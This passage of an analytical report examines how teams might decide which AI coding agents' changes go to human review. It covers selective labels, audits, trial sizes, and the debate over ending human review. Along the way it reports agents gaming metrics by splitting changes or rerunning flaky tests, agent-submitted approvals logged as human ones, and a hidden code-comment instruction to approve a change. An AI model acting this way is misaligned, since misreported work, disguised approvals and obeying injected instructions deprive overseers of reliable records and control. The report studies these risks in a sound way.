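The new process prompted more discussion and revision with very little delay, but it may not have prevented any failures. Paraspatki and colleagues acknowledge that these outcomes are proxies, and they report no incident counts. The lower risk scores come from the same model that flagged the changes, so code authors may have removed whatever raised the score without making the code safer. The abandoned changes may include sound ones that no longer seemed worth the trouble as well as dangerous ones. Reviewers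 wrote 6% more comments but spent only 1% more time looking at the code, which is weak evidence that they read it more closely.

Even incident counts might not have settled the matter. In Meta's earlier test of the score, about 0.9% of the changes ranked in the riskiest 5% caused incidents. At that rate, each half of the experiment would have had about 70 incidents, so the experiment could have reliably detected a drop only if it was roughly 40% or more.

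Engineers complained that the recommended reviewers often lacked the right knowledge. Meta's recommender predicted who would respond to a change, so the company trained a new one to favor people who had recently worked on the same files or with the same author. The second experiment compared the two recommenders for two weeks on 5,372 changes from the riskiest 2.5%.

Reviewers chosen by the new system wrote 9.94% more comments and approved 7.77% more changes. The total time reviewers spent on each change rose by 10.79%. However, there was no significant difference in total comments, rejections, abandoned changes or final risk scores. Better-matched reviewers participated more, but there is no sign yet that the code they approved was safer.

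### Approvals that may not record a judgment

Experiments like these depend on knowing what people did, which a company's approval log may not record. At Bashi AI, 71 of the 263 merges under the approval rule rested only on approvals that an agent had submitted through the technical lead's account. In 57 of those 71, Manji also found markers of an agent's work on the change itself, yet GitHub's record showed one person approving another's work.

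A detailed written review doesn't prove that a person read the code either. On 14 October, one engineer approved eight related pull requests within ten minutes, each with a written review of 459 to 870 characters. The pull requests changed a total of 1,325 lines in 56 files. The engineer may have studied the changes beforehand, but one of the company's two engineers told Manji that review agents draft such reviews.

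A log of "human approvals" may therefore record only whose account submitted them. A team that used Bashi AI's log to estimate how many faults people catch would be measuring a mixture of human and automated review. If agents submitted many of the approvals, the team could blame people for faults that agents missed, or credit people with faults that agents found. Manji proposes giving agents their own accounts and counting only approvals from accounts that no agent can use. Even then, a team would have to ask its reviewers what they check before they approve.

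At the same company, an engineer caught a problem that automated checks had missed. The checks had passed on an agent-built change, but when the engineer ran a test on it five times, the test failed three times. The engineer called the pass "green by luck", and the team fixed the problem before merging. Rereading the changed lines would probably not have revealed the problem.

Many developers say they don't fully understand the AI-written code they review. In a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe by the engineering publication LeadDev, only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. Kerner (2026), in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, reports that 82% said developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging. But 58% said they understand the intent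 rather than every detail, and another 11% mostly check that the code runs and passes its tests.

CodeRabbit, which sells an automated reviewer, sponsored the survey and benefits if companies believe people can't keep up. The answers are also self-reports, and in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, people's confidence was a poor guide to whether they had caught a defect. Only 22% of respondents said their organizations track defects that reach production. Most of the others probably can't tell directly whether their human reviews prevent such defects.

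### Why more escalation can mean less scrutiny

People may also review less carefully as they approve more of an agent's work. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) follows 400 people through 11,429 reviews of agents' pull requests. As they gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and the effort they put into inline comments fell by 22%. The typical pull request did not get smaller, and the approval rate for human-written changes in the same repositories fell. The paper suggests that growing workloads led reviewers to approve by reflex.

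Reviewers may instead have learned, correctly, that the agents' work needed less checking, or learned which tasks to give an agent. Telling good judgment from complacency requires knowing which approved changes turned out to be faulty, and approval rates and comments don't show that.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) looks for such faults at one company and finds no clear increase. In the week after an AI-labeled pull request was merged, its author was 5.3 percentage points more likely to submit a bug fix than in the week after other pull requests. But the author was also 4.8 points more likely to submit a new feature, so the extra fixes seem to reflect more work overall rather than more faults. The method is crude because it counts fixes unrelated to the original change and misses fixes by anyone else.

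The growing volume may reduce scrutiny of human-written code too. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds that in open-source AI research projects, human comments per thousand changed lines fell for all pull requests, including those with no sign of AI use. Longer changes could explain some of the drop. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 46% of surveyed developers were often worried that overreliance on AI would make reviews shallower.

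Attention can fade even within a single review. Tufano and colleagues cite an experiment with 106 developers and students, who were more likely to find a bug in a file they inspected early. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* proposes that reviewers also get worse over time, because shallow reviews give them less practice and less knowledge of the code. This theory comes from practitioners' opinions, and nobody has yet measured the decline.

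Sending people more changes can therefore make each review less valuable, because the added changes are usually less risky than those already selected and every change gets less attention. In the earlier example, 400 changes were risky enough to justify a review, but reviewers had time for half-hour reviews of only 200. Suppose the average fault rate is 4% among the riskiest 200 and 2% among the other 200.

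The riskiest 200 changes contain eight faults. If people review only those changes and catch 36% of the faults, they find about 2.9. If a manager escalates all 400 changes, there are twelve faults to find, but reviewers have only 15 minutes for each change. They will find more faults than they would in the riskiest 200 only if they still catch more than 24%. At 20%, they would find 2.4.

Detection would fall most among the riskiest changes. At the 20% detection rate, reviewers would find only 1.6 of the eight faults in the first 200 changes, because they would spend half their time on changes half as likely to be faulty. Adding routine edits to the queue could therefore make a reviewer more likely to miss a mistake in the billing formula.

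## How can an escalation policy be tested when most changes skip human review?

A team that sends only the riskiest changes to human reviewers protects their attention but learns little about the changes that nobody reads. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) named this difficulty and used bail as an example. A court learns whether a defendant comes back for trial only if the judge released them, so the known outcomes don't come from a random sample of defendants.

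In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) describes meeting the same problem at a company that made small loans. The company had repayment records for people whom loan officers had approved and a model would have rejected, but not for people whom the officers had rejected and the model would have approved.

Human verdicts exist only for escalated changes, and a change's effect on the running service is known only if the change was merged.

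### How a kind of change never comes to look risky

Suppose a team's agents write 1,000 changes a month, 800 to web pages and 200 to database queries, and 4% of each kind are faulty. The team's first risk model rates page edits as safe, so the policy escalates every database edit and no page edits. If reviewers catch 36% of faults, as in the earlier cost example, they record about three of the eight faulty database edits. The 32 faulty page edits merge, and nobody records them.

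If the team retrains its model on these records and counts unreviewed changes as sound, the model will learn a fault rate of 1.4% for database edits and zero for page edits. A new version of the coding agent could then double the true rate for page edits without affecting the records. The records also make the policy look much better than it is, because every recorded fault was in a change that it escalated, although 80% of all faults never reached a reviewer.

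Leaving unreviewed changes out of the training data avoids the false zeros, but the model must then extrapolate from database edits to page edits. Wei (2021), in *Decision-Making Under Selective Labels*, calls this the most common approach and warns that it may give poor results. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, prove that its errors can be as large as the model's settings allow. In their example, put in lending terms, every applicant would repay, but the lender rejects 90% of them because of their type. The best available model, if trained on everyone's outcomes, would give each applicant a 50% chance of repaying. A model retrained only on accepted applicants ends up giving the other 90% the lowest chance of repaying that its settings allow, and nothing in its data contradicts this.

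Statisticians often correct a sample by giving extra weight to the cases it under-represents. De-Arteaga (2018) explains why such corrections often fail under selective labels, even when the data include everything that influenced the original decisions. For example, a team that has reviewed no page edits has none to give extra weight to.

The team can still calculate limits on how many faults reviewers would find under a new policy. D'Amour describes a method by Ben-Michael and colleagues that assumes first the best and then the worst about every case without an outcome. Suppose the new policy would escalate the 200 database edits and 100 of the page edits. Reviewers would find about three faults in the database edits and anywhere from none to 100 in the page edits. If the team has good reason to believe that reviewers would object to at most 5% of page edits, the total must be between about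 three and eight. Valdrighi and colleagues use limits like these to train a model, and prove that it stays within a certain distance of a model trained on complete data. That distance shrinks as the limits get tighter or more cases get outcomes.

### Reverts, incidents and later fixes

Merged changes leave other evidence, whether or not a human reviewed them. A team may later revert a change, fix it or trace an incident to it.

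| Outcome | Delay | Attribution | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revert | Until someone notices a problem | Usually clear, if the revert names the change | Faults that people repair without reverting |
| Production incident | Until the faulty code runs in the wrong conditions | Unclear when several changes merge close together | Small faults, and larger ones that engineers fix quietly |
| Later bug fix | Days to years | Someone has to trace the fix to the original change | Faults that nobody has found or fixed |

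The delay before a fault is found or fixed depends heavily on which faults researchers count. In *Who Finishes the Job?*, half of the fixes that arrived within 30 days came in the first week, but the study could not count fixes that took longer than 30 days. *Detecting Concept Drift for the reliability prediction of Software Defects* (2023) cites research in which faults took between one day and over 11 years to come to light, with medians typically around 90 days or less.

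Researchers who train models to predict faulty changes often label a change as sound if no fault has been found after a waiting period. *IRJIT* (2022) points out that some of these changes later turn out to be faulty. If the median time to discover a fault is 90 days, a 90-day wait mislabels half of the changes that are eventually found to be faulty.

*SWE-sweep* (2026), a benchmark for finding and fixing bugs, contains much older faults. Each test uses a snapshot of a project. The lines that developers later repaired had been unchanged for a median of 481 days at the time of the snapshot, and the repair came another 293 days later. A snapshot is more likely to contain a long-lived fault than one fixed within a week, so the usual delay before a repair is probably shorter.

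The number of fixes also depends on how much time people spend fixing bugs. *PROBE* (2026), which compares the bugs that coding agents find with those that maintainers fix, therefore measures time in bug-fixing commits. In calendar time, a drop in fixes could mean either that fewer bugs remain or that people are doing less fixing.

Tracing a fix to its cause is also error-prone. The basic form of SZZ, the tracing method used for CRBugBench, works back from the lines that a fix deletes or alters. *AgentSZZ* (2026) describes versions that ignore blank lines, comments and, for Java, refactoring. But the basic method can't trace a fix that only adds lines. If the developer repairs the invoice list by adding a separate check for customers with no invoices, SZZ won't find the faulty formula.

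Looking for later fixes to the same files is even less precise. In *Who Finishes the Job?*, 22.9% of agents' merged pull requests had such a fix within 30 days, but only 4.5% had one that repaired the original change.

Different outcomes can also rank agents in opposite orders. In Kraishan's study, Codex had the lowest revert rate of the five products and Devin the highest. But in *Who Finishes the Job?*, Codex's changes had the highest rate of later verified fixes, 5.5%, compared with 3.7% for Devin's. Codex would therefore rank as the most trustworthy agent under a policy based on reverts and the least trustworthy under one based on fixes. The comparison is rough because the studies covered different projects and followed changes for different periods.

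Even for a single outcome, results can conflict depending on how the data are analyzed. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) followed 854,139 lines of merged code to see whether agents' code was modified sooner than people's, and repeated the analysis in 88 ways. When the researchers treated every line as independent, Devin's code was modified significantly sooner in 15 of 22 comparisons across repositories. That number fell to 3 when they allowed for lines in the same repository changing together, no more than they found with randomly shuffled labels. For agents that work under closer human supervision, mostly Copilot, the method affected the size of the difference but not its direction.

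Incidents are closest to the harm a team wants to prevent, but they are rare, and Adams and colleagues acknowledge that Meta's engineers may fix a fault without declaring an incident. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* describes a proposal by Chan and colleagues to record defects by severity and by how long they took to find. These records would separate trivial faults from serious ones, but the information would still arrive late.

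### Better numbers without better code

If a team uses these outcomes to decide how much freedom an agent gets, the agent's developers and users have a reason to improve the numbers. The easiest way is to submit more changes. An agent that causes two incidents in 100 changes has an incident rate of 2%. If it splits the same work into 300 changes and causes the same two incidents, the rate falls to 0.67%.

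An agent can also repair its own mistake in a later pull request that adds a feature. *Who Finishes the Job?* would miss that repair because it counts only pull requests classed as fixes. Rewriting faulty code instead of reverting it keeps the revert rate low, and a manager can keep a failure off the incident record by classing it as minor. All of this can happen without any intent to deceive. If a company selects or trains agents for low revert rates, it will favor any habit that lowers the rate, including habits that don't improve the code.

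Errors in the records can have the same effect. At Bashi AI, a merge script recorded failed checks as passing. Manji discovered this by searching GitHub's own records for an approval and a passing check on each merged version. By default, GitHub returns only the latest run of a check, which would hide earlier failures if an agent reran an unreliable test until it passed, so Manji included every run.

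*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) illustrates the general danger that a measure can keep rising after real quality has peaked. A team can notice this only if it also measures quality another way, such as by having people read a sample of the merged code.

### Dry runs

A team can test a policy before relying on it by recording its decisions while people still review every change. Dash0's *AutoMerge approves your pull requests* describes a product that starts this way. AI evaluators score each pull request from 0 to 100 on criteria that the team can edit, such as how much damage the change could do. AutoMerge approves a pull request if the weighted score reaches a threshold and no single score is too low. In a dry run, it only posts its decision as a comment. Dash0 then compares these decisions with what reviewers did and reports how often they match as "Agreement with humans".

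During a dry run, humans review every change, so the selective labels problem temporarily disappears. But agreement with reviewers is a weak test of a policy. If reviewers approve 95% of changes, a policy that approves everything agrees with them 95% of the time. In an example from Jarmak, two graders both pass 85 of 100 items, both fail 5, and disagree about 10. They agree on 90%, but graders with the same pass rates would agree on 82% by chance, so Cohen's kappa is only 0.44. Agreement also includes cases where the policy and the reviewer approve the same faulty change.

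The most useful result is the list of changes that the policy would have merged but a reviewer stopped. Suppose the policy would have merged 600 changes, and reviewers found real faults in six of them. If reviewers catch 36% of faults, about 17 of the 600 were faulty, or 2.8%.

Dash0 uses reviewers' decisions to grade AutoMerge, but AutoMerge's comments may influence those reviewers, as automated reviews seemed to do in the experiment by Tufano and colleagues. Hiding the policy's decision until the reviewer has finished would make the test fairer.

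AutoMerge also lets a team try new criteria on past pull requests. This works well for changes from the dry run, because people reviewed them all. Once unattended merging begins, the changes that AutoMerge approves no longer get an independent verdict.

### Auditing unattended merges

After the dry run, a team can have people review a random sample of the changes the policy would let through. If they review the changes before the merge, they can also keep any faults they find from being merged.

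Suppose 1% of these changes are faulty, and the team audits 200 of them and catches 36% of the faults they contain. The audit will find 200 × 0.01 × 0.36, or about 0.7 faults on average, and has a 49% chance of finding none. If it finds none, the team could rule out only fault rates above about 4.1% with 95% confidence. To rule out rates above 1%, the team would have to audit about 830 changes without finding a fault, which would take 415 hours at half an hour each.

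More thorough audits would help. If auditors run the code on real data and catch 80% of faults, they will find 1.6 on average in the same 200 changes. The team also needs to know what share of faults its auditors catch to convert the number they find into a fault rate. It could measure this share by mixing in old changes whose faults were discovered later. With 100 of these, it would know the share to within about nine percentage points.

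Reviewers shouldn't know whether a change was escalated or selected for an audit, because they may look harder at a change they've been warned about. That would violate an assumption of the method D'Amour describes, that a case's outcome doesn't depend on how the decision about it was made. The method also assumes that the decision on one case doesn't affect the others. This assumption fails in code review if extra escalations leave people less time for each change.

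Reviewers who audit changes purely at random spend most of their time on routine ones. Jarmak gives the example of 1,000 items, of which 950 are routine, 30 borderline and 20 defective. A typical random sample of 100 has only two defective items, so missing one of them cuts the measured detection rate by 50 percentage points. Oversampling uncertain cases gives more information about them, but the team must then correct its estimates for the oversampling.

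Suppose a policy lets 10,000 changes through, of which 9,000 have very low risk scores and 1,000 are just below the threshold. The team audits 100 from each group and finds one fault among the low-risk changes and four among the borderline ones. Each audited low-risk change represents 90 changes, and each borderline one represents 10. The team estimates that a reviewer would find 1 × 90 + 4 × 10 = 130 faults in all 10,000 changes, a rate of 1.3%. Without this weighting, five faults in 200 audits would give a rate of 2.5%.

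The estimate depends heavily on the single fault found in the low-risk group. If the audit had found none there, the estimated total would be 40, and with two it would be 220. Weighted audits are therefore best for deciding where to put the threshold, while a simple random sample gives a slightly more reliable overall rate in this example.

Every kind of change needs some chance of being audited. In the earlier example, auditing a tenth of the page edits would mean reading 80 a month and finding about 14 faults a year. That would be enough to show that page edits were about as risky as database edits.

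### Randomizing the threshold

Audits estimate how many faults get through, but they don't show how much harm more escalation would prevent. To find out, a team can randomly assign half of its changes to an escalation threshold of 1% and the other half to a threshold of 3%. Only changes with scores between 1% and 3% are treated differently, so the team compares incidents, reverts and later fixes among those. People still review every change to billing code and other protected paths, so the trial can't measure the effect of escalation there.

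According to D'Amour, a randomized trial of two deployed systems can measure the difference between them even though some individual outcomes remain unknown. For a policy that has never made real decisions, past data give only an upper and a lower limit.

The main obstacle is size. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the failure rates without and with human review, the number of changes needed in each half of the trial is about

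7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²,

for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level.

| Outcome | Rate without review | Rate with review | Changes in each half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident, if review prevents half | 0.2% | 0.1% | 23,500 |
| Incident, if review prevents 36% | 0.2% | 0.128% | 49,600 |
| Revert, if review prevents 36% | 6% | 3.84% | 1,600 |

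Bashi AI would need about 14 years at its 2026 pace to collect enough changes for even the first row. Anthropic would need less than six weeks if a tenth of its 17,000 changes per weekday scored between the two thresholds. These figures assume that changes are independent, which can be misleading, as Rahman and colleagues' results for Devin show. A real trial would therefore probably need more changes.

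Many more companies could run a trial based on reverts, but it could miss an important benefit. Human review might prevent a few expensive incidents without much changing the number of reverts.

### The data that would settle most disputes

The ideal dataset would contain ordinary changes, with faults at their natural rate, that had been randomly assigned to human review or to merging without it. It would record which version of the agent wrote each change and track the code for at least a year. No public dataset or trial appears to have all these features.

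| Source | Natural fault rate | Random assignment to human review | Agent version | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Studies of AIDev | Yes, in public projects | No | Usually only the product | 30 days to several months |
| CRBugBench | No, every task has a fault | No | Not recorded | Years for some faults |
| Meta's RADAR | Yes, but Meta has not released the data | No | Not published | Not published |
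| Meta's reviewer experiments | Only high-risk changes | No, only the way of choosing reviewers | Not published | No incident counts |

Meta's reviewer experiments show that a large company can randomize part of its review process. The missing step is to randomize which changes are escalated to a human.

*Autonomous Code Review* (2026) tested automated review directly, but on a very small scale. Coding agents completed 40 runs on 12 GitHub issues, and four of the resulting changes passed hidden tests. The same four had passed before the automated review, so the review did not change the test results. The study had no group with human reviewers, and it concludes that answering the broader question would require a new trial that includes such a group.

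A company that ran such a trial would have to keep better records than most do now. At Bashi AI, 428 of the 786 merged pull requests came from Manji's account with no marker of an agent's work. Manji could check 342 of these against saved transcripts, which showed that agents had opened 330 of those 342. Claude Code deletes its transcripts after about 30 days, so a team that wants to study faults a year later must save the transcripts separately. It should also record each change's risk score and chance of escalation, along with the threshold at the time, because nobody can correct for an uneven sample without them.

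A trial would also cause some incidents. Suppose a company draws the trial's changes from those that people now review, and that this review prevents 36% of incidents, as in the second row of the sample-size table. Leaving 49,600 changes unreviewed would cause about 36 extra incidents and save about 24,800 hours of review, or roughly 690 hours per extra incident. If an average incident in that code takes less than 690 hours of work to handle, the company would save money even during the trial.

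## Are new decision models needed, or would fixed rules or full automation do?

Most teams will have to choose an escalation policy long before anyone runs such a trial. Some writers would stop requiring human review for most changes, while others would require a person to approve every merge. A team could also write fixed rules about which files and kinds of change need human review, or use a policy that adjusts as results come in. Supporters of these four policies disagree partly because some want review to do more than find faults.

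### Ending required human review

In *The End of Code Review*, Martin Monperrus of KTH Royal Institute of Technology argues that agents can meet every goal of code review at lower cost. The goals are finding defects, enforcing standards, spreading knowledge and keeping a team aware of its members' work. Monperrus calls requiring people to review agent-written code "a dead end". He argues that reviewers approve the code without real scrutiny because it looks right and passes its tests. Agents also write faster than people can read, so the queue grows until review becomes a formality. The requirement therefore slows a team down and gives it little assurance about the code.

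The evidence on volume supports this. According to Engineering Enablement, a newsletter from the company DX, changes that people merged at Meta had 106% more lines than a year earlier. If all changes grew that much, the 51% rise in the number of changes would mean about three times as many lines to review per developer.

The evidence on detection is weaker. Monperrus reports no new experiment and relies partly on agents' progress on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real GitHub issues. Agents' success rate there rose from under 2% to over 70% in about two years, but the benchmark gives them a known problem to fix, so it doesn't measure how well they find unknown ones. The claim that agents' review comments match those of trained reviewers rests on studies from 2022 and 2023. An earlier draft listed comparing how well agents and people detect defects as future research.

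CRBugBench has since provided some of that comparison, with mixed results. Claude Opus 5 found 64% of the faults that human reviewers had missed but missed a fifth of those they had caught. Yang and colleagues designed the benchmark to test only bug-finding and left subjective and domain-specific judgments to people.

Whether human review is still worthwhile depends on how much harm a fault does as well as how many faults the automated reviewer catches. In the earlier example, 5% of changes were faulty, a merged fault lost the team 100 hours, and people caught 36% of what the automated reviewer missed. Human review was worthwhile when the automated reviewer caught 72% of faults. If it caught 90%, only 0.7% of the changes it cleared would be faulty, which is below the 1.4% threshold, so the team should stop reading those changes. For a billing formula whose failure would lose the team 1,000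 hours, the automated reviewer would have to catch about 98% of faults before the team could stop. Monperrus believes that human review is already not worth the effort, but some code will need it for much longer than other code.

Monperrus also considers the serious objection that a language model may silently approve work it is unsure about, whereas an unsure human reviewer will usually say so. The proposed remedies are to require agreement among several independent agents and train reviewers to report their uncertainty accurately. Neither is reliable yet. In CRBugBench, three different models together found no more faults than three runs of one model, and Kudum and colleagues found that models' stated probabilities varied between identical requests.

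An attacker could also use a code comment to hide an instruction to approve the change. Monperrus accepts that nobody has fully solved this problem, which human reviewers don't have. A team can reduce the danger by limiting automated approval to changes from trusted authors, as PyTorch does.

Despite its title, the paper would still have people approve high-risk changes, new architecture and regulated code for which a named person must bear legal responsibility. People would also step in when agents report uncertainty or a change crosses "an explicit risk threshold". The paper doesn't explain how to set that threshold, so a team that accepts its argument still needs an escalation policy.

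### A person at every merge

Chowdhury and colleagues advise teams to require human approval before merging, because people can judge context. They also recommend that automated comments prompt a human review instead of going straight to the developer. Some developers agree for a more personal reason, with one telling DX that "my approval puts my name on it". Others did not want AI to merge changes at all.

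*Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* proposes a detailed design that keeps people in charge. Agents first draft the pull request's description, comment on the code and suggest fixes, and the author must verify this work before submitting the change. Other agents then check whether the change does what the original issue asked, run the code and estimate the risk of bugs. Finally, a human reviewer approves the change or asks for revisions. The risk score comes with reasons, such as earlier incidents in the same file, and helps to choose the reviewer and direct their attention, but it doesn't determine whether a person reviews the change. The paper does not test the design.

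Whether a team has time to read every change depends on its size and output. Bashi AI merged about 65 pull requests a week, so spending half an hour on each would take its three engineers 11 hours a week apiece. That is possible, but DX found that developers ideally want to spend only about 7% of their time on review, or less than three hours of a 40-hour week. Anthropic produces too many changes for its engineers to read them all.

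According to the newsletter, though, companies cause much of the burden themselves by allowing large, poorly explained changes. Better descriptions and smaller changes would make each review easier, but splitting up a change doesn't reduce the total number of lines to read.

Requiring human approval also doesn't guarantee that it has any effect. Jarmak built a queue to hold actions for human approval, then found that some scripts bypassed it when a component was missing. Jarmak recommends testing such controls against four conditions from Sterz and colleagues. The person must be able to stop the action, see the relevant evidence, decide without undue pressure, and be prepared to do the job. A reviewer with hundreds of changes waiting and no way to run the code would probably fail at least two of these.

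Selective review may catch more misbehavior than blanket oversight. Jarmak cites an experiment by Kale and colleagues in which AI monitors watched agents for hidden misbehavior. Sending people only selected cases raised the detection rate by about 15% compared with blanket oversight, at a false-alarm rate of 1%. The experiment used staged misbehavior, so the size of the gain may not carry over to code review.

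### Fixed rules

Jarmak recommends fixed rules for violations that a program can identify exactly, such as an edit outside an allowed folder or a missing approval. Asking a model to make the same judgment only adds randomness. Fixed rules are also easier to audit, because rerunning them on last year's changes gives the same results. A coding agent can't get around them with a persuasive description. They also work for code that rarely changes, because they need no track record.

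Many reviewers already make distinctions like these. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries, found through open-source projects and LinkedIn. More than three-quarters had reviewed at least ten AI-written pull requests. The table shows the share who said they were "likely" or "very likely" to accept each change without further explanation once the tests had passed.

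| Kind of change | Written by a person | Written by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk cleanup | 86.2% | 73.6% |
| Documentation | 85.4% | 66.9% |
| Tests for existing behavior | 79.5% | 61.5% |
| Refactoring | 52.3% | 19.7% |
| Performance | 23.0% | 12.1% |
| Parallel processing | 12.1% | 11.3% |
| Complex new features | 11.7% | 7.5% |
| Login and security | 8.4% | 5.4% |

The kind of change made more difference than who wrote it. Refactoring had the largest gap between human and AI authors, probably because passing tests don't prove that a program's behavior stayed the same. The true effect of AI authorship may be smaller than these gaps, because the AI question always came second and asked specifically about human explanation. Respondents may also act differently from how they say they would.

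Many respondents will review a change only if it meets certain conditions. Two-thirds (66.5%) wanted AI-written changes to pass their tests first, and 64.9% were more likely to postpone or skip a change with a vague, AI-generated description. A team can apply such conditions without using a reviewer's time by sending changes that don't meet them back to the coding agent.

The researchers asked respondents which one guideline they would change, and 171 gave usable answers. A third of them wanted evidence suited to the type of change under review, such as a rollback plan for a database migration, and 15% wanted sensitive changes to go to particular experts or owners. None of the six groups of proposals involved a model that learns when to escalate, although people naturally tend to propose rules when asked about guidelines.

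Fixed rules miss differences between changes of the same kind. That is why, at Meta, experts' lists of important files caught far fewer incident-causing changes than a risk model that flagged the same number of changes.

Fixed rules also stay the same when an agent gets better or worse. In the cost example, having people review the changes that the automated reviewer cleared saved a net 123 hours per 1,000 changes when 5% were faulty, but wasted 86 hours when 3% were. A rule requiring those reviews would therefore waste some time if the agent improved. A rule that let cleared changes merge unread would waste much more if the agent got much worse, about 1,170 hours per 1,000 changes if 15% were faulty.

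A team can revise fixed rules, or write rules that respond to results. The military inspection standard MIL-STD-105E specifies when inspectors must tighten or relax their checks, and Meta's 60-day requirement for runbooks works similarly. Neither needs a trained model, and an auditor can check both. Such rules would respond to a decline once reverts or incidents revealed it, but they would still treat similar changes alike.

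### A policy that learns

The case for a learned policy is that the numbers in the calculation keep changing. Claude's detection rate in CRBugBench rose by about half in five months, teams keep replacing their coding agents, and reviewers have more time in some weeks than in others. A policy that updates its estimates could respond to these changes sooner than people revising rules by hand.

But frequent change also makes old data less useful, and a policy might always be based on data from an agent that the team has just replaced. Jarmak concludes that when serious failures are too rare for a team to collect enough cases, the team shouldn't give an agent more autonomy because of its local record, however clean.

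A learned policy can still use information that stays valid after the agent is updated, such as which code has caused incidents, how often people catch faults in it and how long reviews take. The part that depends on the agent can be small, perhaps one fault rate for each broad kind of change. Jarmak proposes a similar combination of learning and fixed rules, in which each kind of action has its own record, a team extends the agent's autonomy one step at a time, and some actions always need a person.

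Jarmak would also record what reviewers correct. A reviewer might approve every database query an agent writes, but only after fixing the date range each time. The approval rate would be 100%, but without review every query would have the wrong date range. One practitioner suggests giving an agent more autonomy once people approve about 95% of its proposals unchanged. Jarmak notes that no measurement supports this figure. A 95% rate in a small sample would also be weak evidence, since 95 unchanged approvals out of 100 are compatible with a true rate as low as 89%.

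A policy that learns from people's records could be unfair to newcomers. If it treats people without a record as risky, their changes wait longest and they struggle to build one. In the survey, 82.4% of respondents gave great weight to a newcomer's professional response to feedback and 81.2% to evidence of testing, but only 23.4% to an active GitHub profile. They generally considered stricter treatment fair when a submission lacked effort or evidence, not just because AI had written it. Scoring the change and its evidence would fit these views better than scoring the person.

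### What a fault probability leaves out

Code review does more than find defects. *Where Accountability Lives* (Farrag and Saber, 2026) cites a study of 570 review comments at Microsoft, in which 14% concerned defects and 29% suggested improvements to the code. Reviewers also learn how the system works, which helps them repair or extend it later.

Monperrus would have agents explain each change when it merges, but accepts that teams would lose informal conversations and need substitutes such as mentoring and pair programming. Explanations may not be enough. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) cites an experiment in which coding agents helped people complete a first task but left them with a weaker understanding of the code. They lost most of their advantage when they had to extend the code without the agent.

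A team can include this benefit in its threshold by subtracting *k*, the value in hours of what the reviewer learns, from the review time *h*. The threshold *h* ÷ (*rC*) then becomes (*h* − *k*) ÷ (*rC*). In the cost example, learning something worth 12 minutes from a half-hour review lowers the threshold from 1.4% to 0.8%. If the lesson is worth more than half an hour, someone should read the change even if it is certainly correct. This might apply to the first change to an unfamiliar component, but not to a routine change such as yet another renamed function.

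Accountability is harder to measure in hours. Farrag and Saber compared the documentation and legal terms of four coding tools. Cursor's terms make the user responsible for evaluating the tool's suggestions, yet its product can evaluate a pull request and approve it if the risk is below a limit the team has set. Farrag and Saber found no record in any of the tools' documentation that would show whether the user had done the required evaluation. A user could therefore be held responsible for a decision that no person made.

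Jarmak's principle is that people should be responsible only for what they can control. If a reviewer can't see the evidence or stop the merge, the company should either give them the ability to do both or hold someone else responsible. For unattended merges, the natural candidate is whoever sets the threshold and can lower it. That person would answer for the policy rather than each change, as a factory manager answers for an inspection plan without inspecting every item.

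Separation of duties means that no one person can both make and approve a sensitive change. It protects against dishonest staff and stolen accounts, so a low probability of faults is no reason to drop it. Rules differ on whether the second party must be human. PCI DSS, the security standard for companies that handle payment cards, allows manual reviews, automated reviews or both. If a company reviews code manually before release, someone other than the author must do the review and management must approve the change (requirement 6.2.3.1). Stanford's *Custom Application Code Change Reviews policy* requires a reviewer other than the author for the university's payment systems.

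SLSA, a framework for protecting software from tampering, is stricter. At Level 4 of its *Source* requirements, two trusted persons must review every change to a protected branch. A draft of the requirements defines a trusted person as a human, so an automated reviewer can't replace either of them. The draft also describes a "trusted robot", a program that may act only in defined contexts and that no single person can influence. An automated reviewer wouldn't qualify if one developer alone could rewrite its instructions.

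### Where the answers really differ

One disagreement is about how many faults remain after automated review. Monperrus's position holds only if the fault rate is below the threshold for most code. Fixed rules are good enough if the rate stays clearly above or below the threshold for each kind of change. A learned policy is worth its extra complexity if the rate often crosses the threshold, or if changes of the same kind differ greatly in risk. Teams can investigate which case applies to them by auditing random samples of their merges.

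They also disagree about how much a human reviewer adds. In the experiment by Tufano and colleagues, developers caught only about 14% of the problems that the automated review had missed. At that rate, the threshold in the cost example rises to 3.6%. If a well-chosen reviewer who could run the code caught 80%, the threshold would fall to 0.6%. Two teams with the same agent and the same costs but different reviewers could therefore correctly reach opposite decisions about a change with a 2% chance of a fault.

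Measurement can't settle whether accountability can be delegated. If someone must be personally accountable for every change, a person has to approve every merge, however rare faults become. If someone only needs to be accountable for the policy, a team can choose among the other three answers based on cost, unless a law, standard or contract requires a human reviewer.
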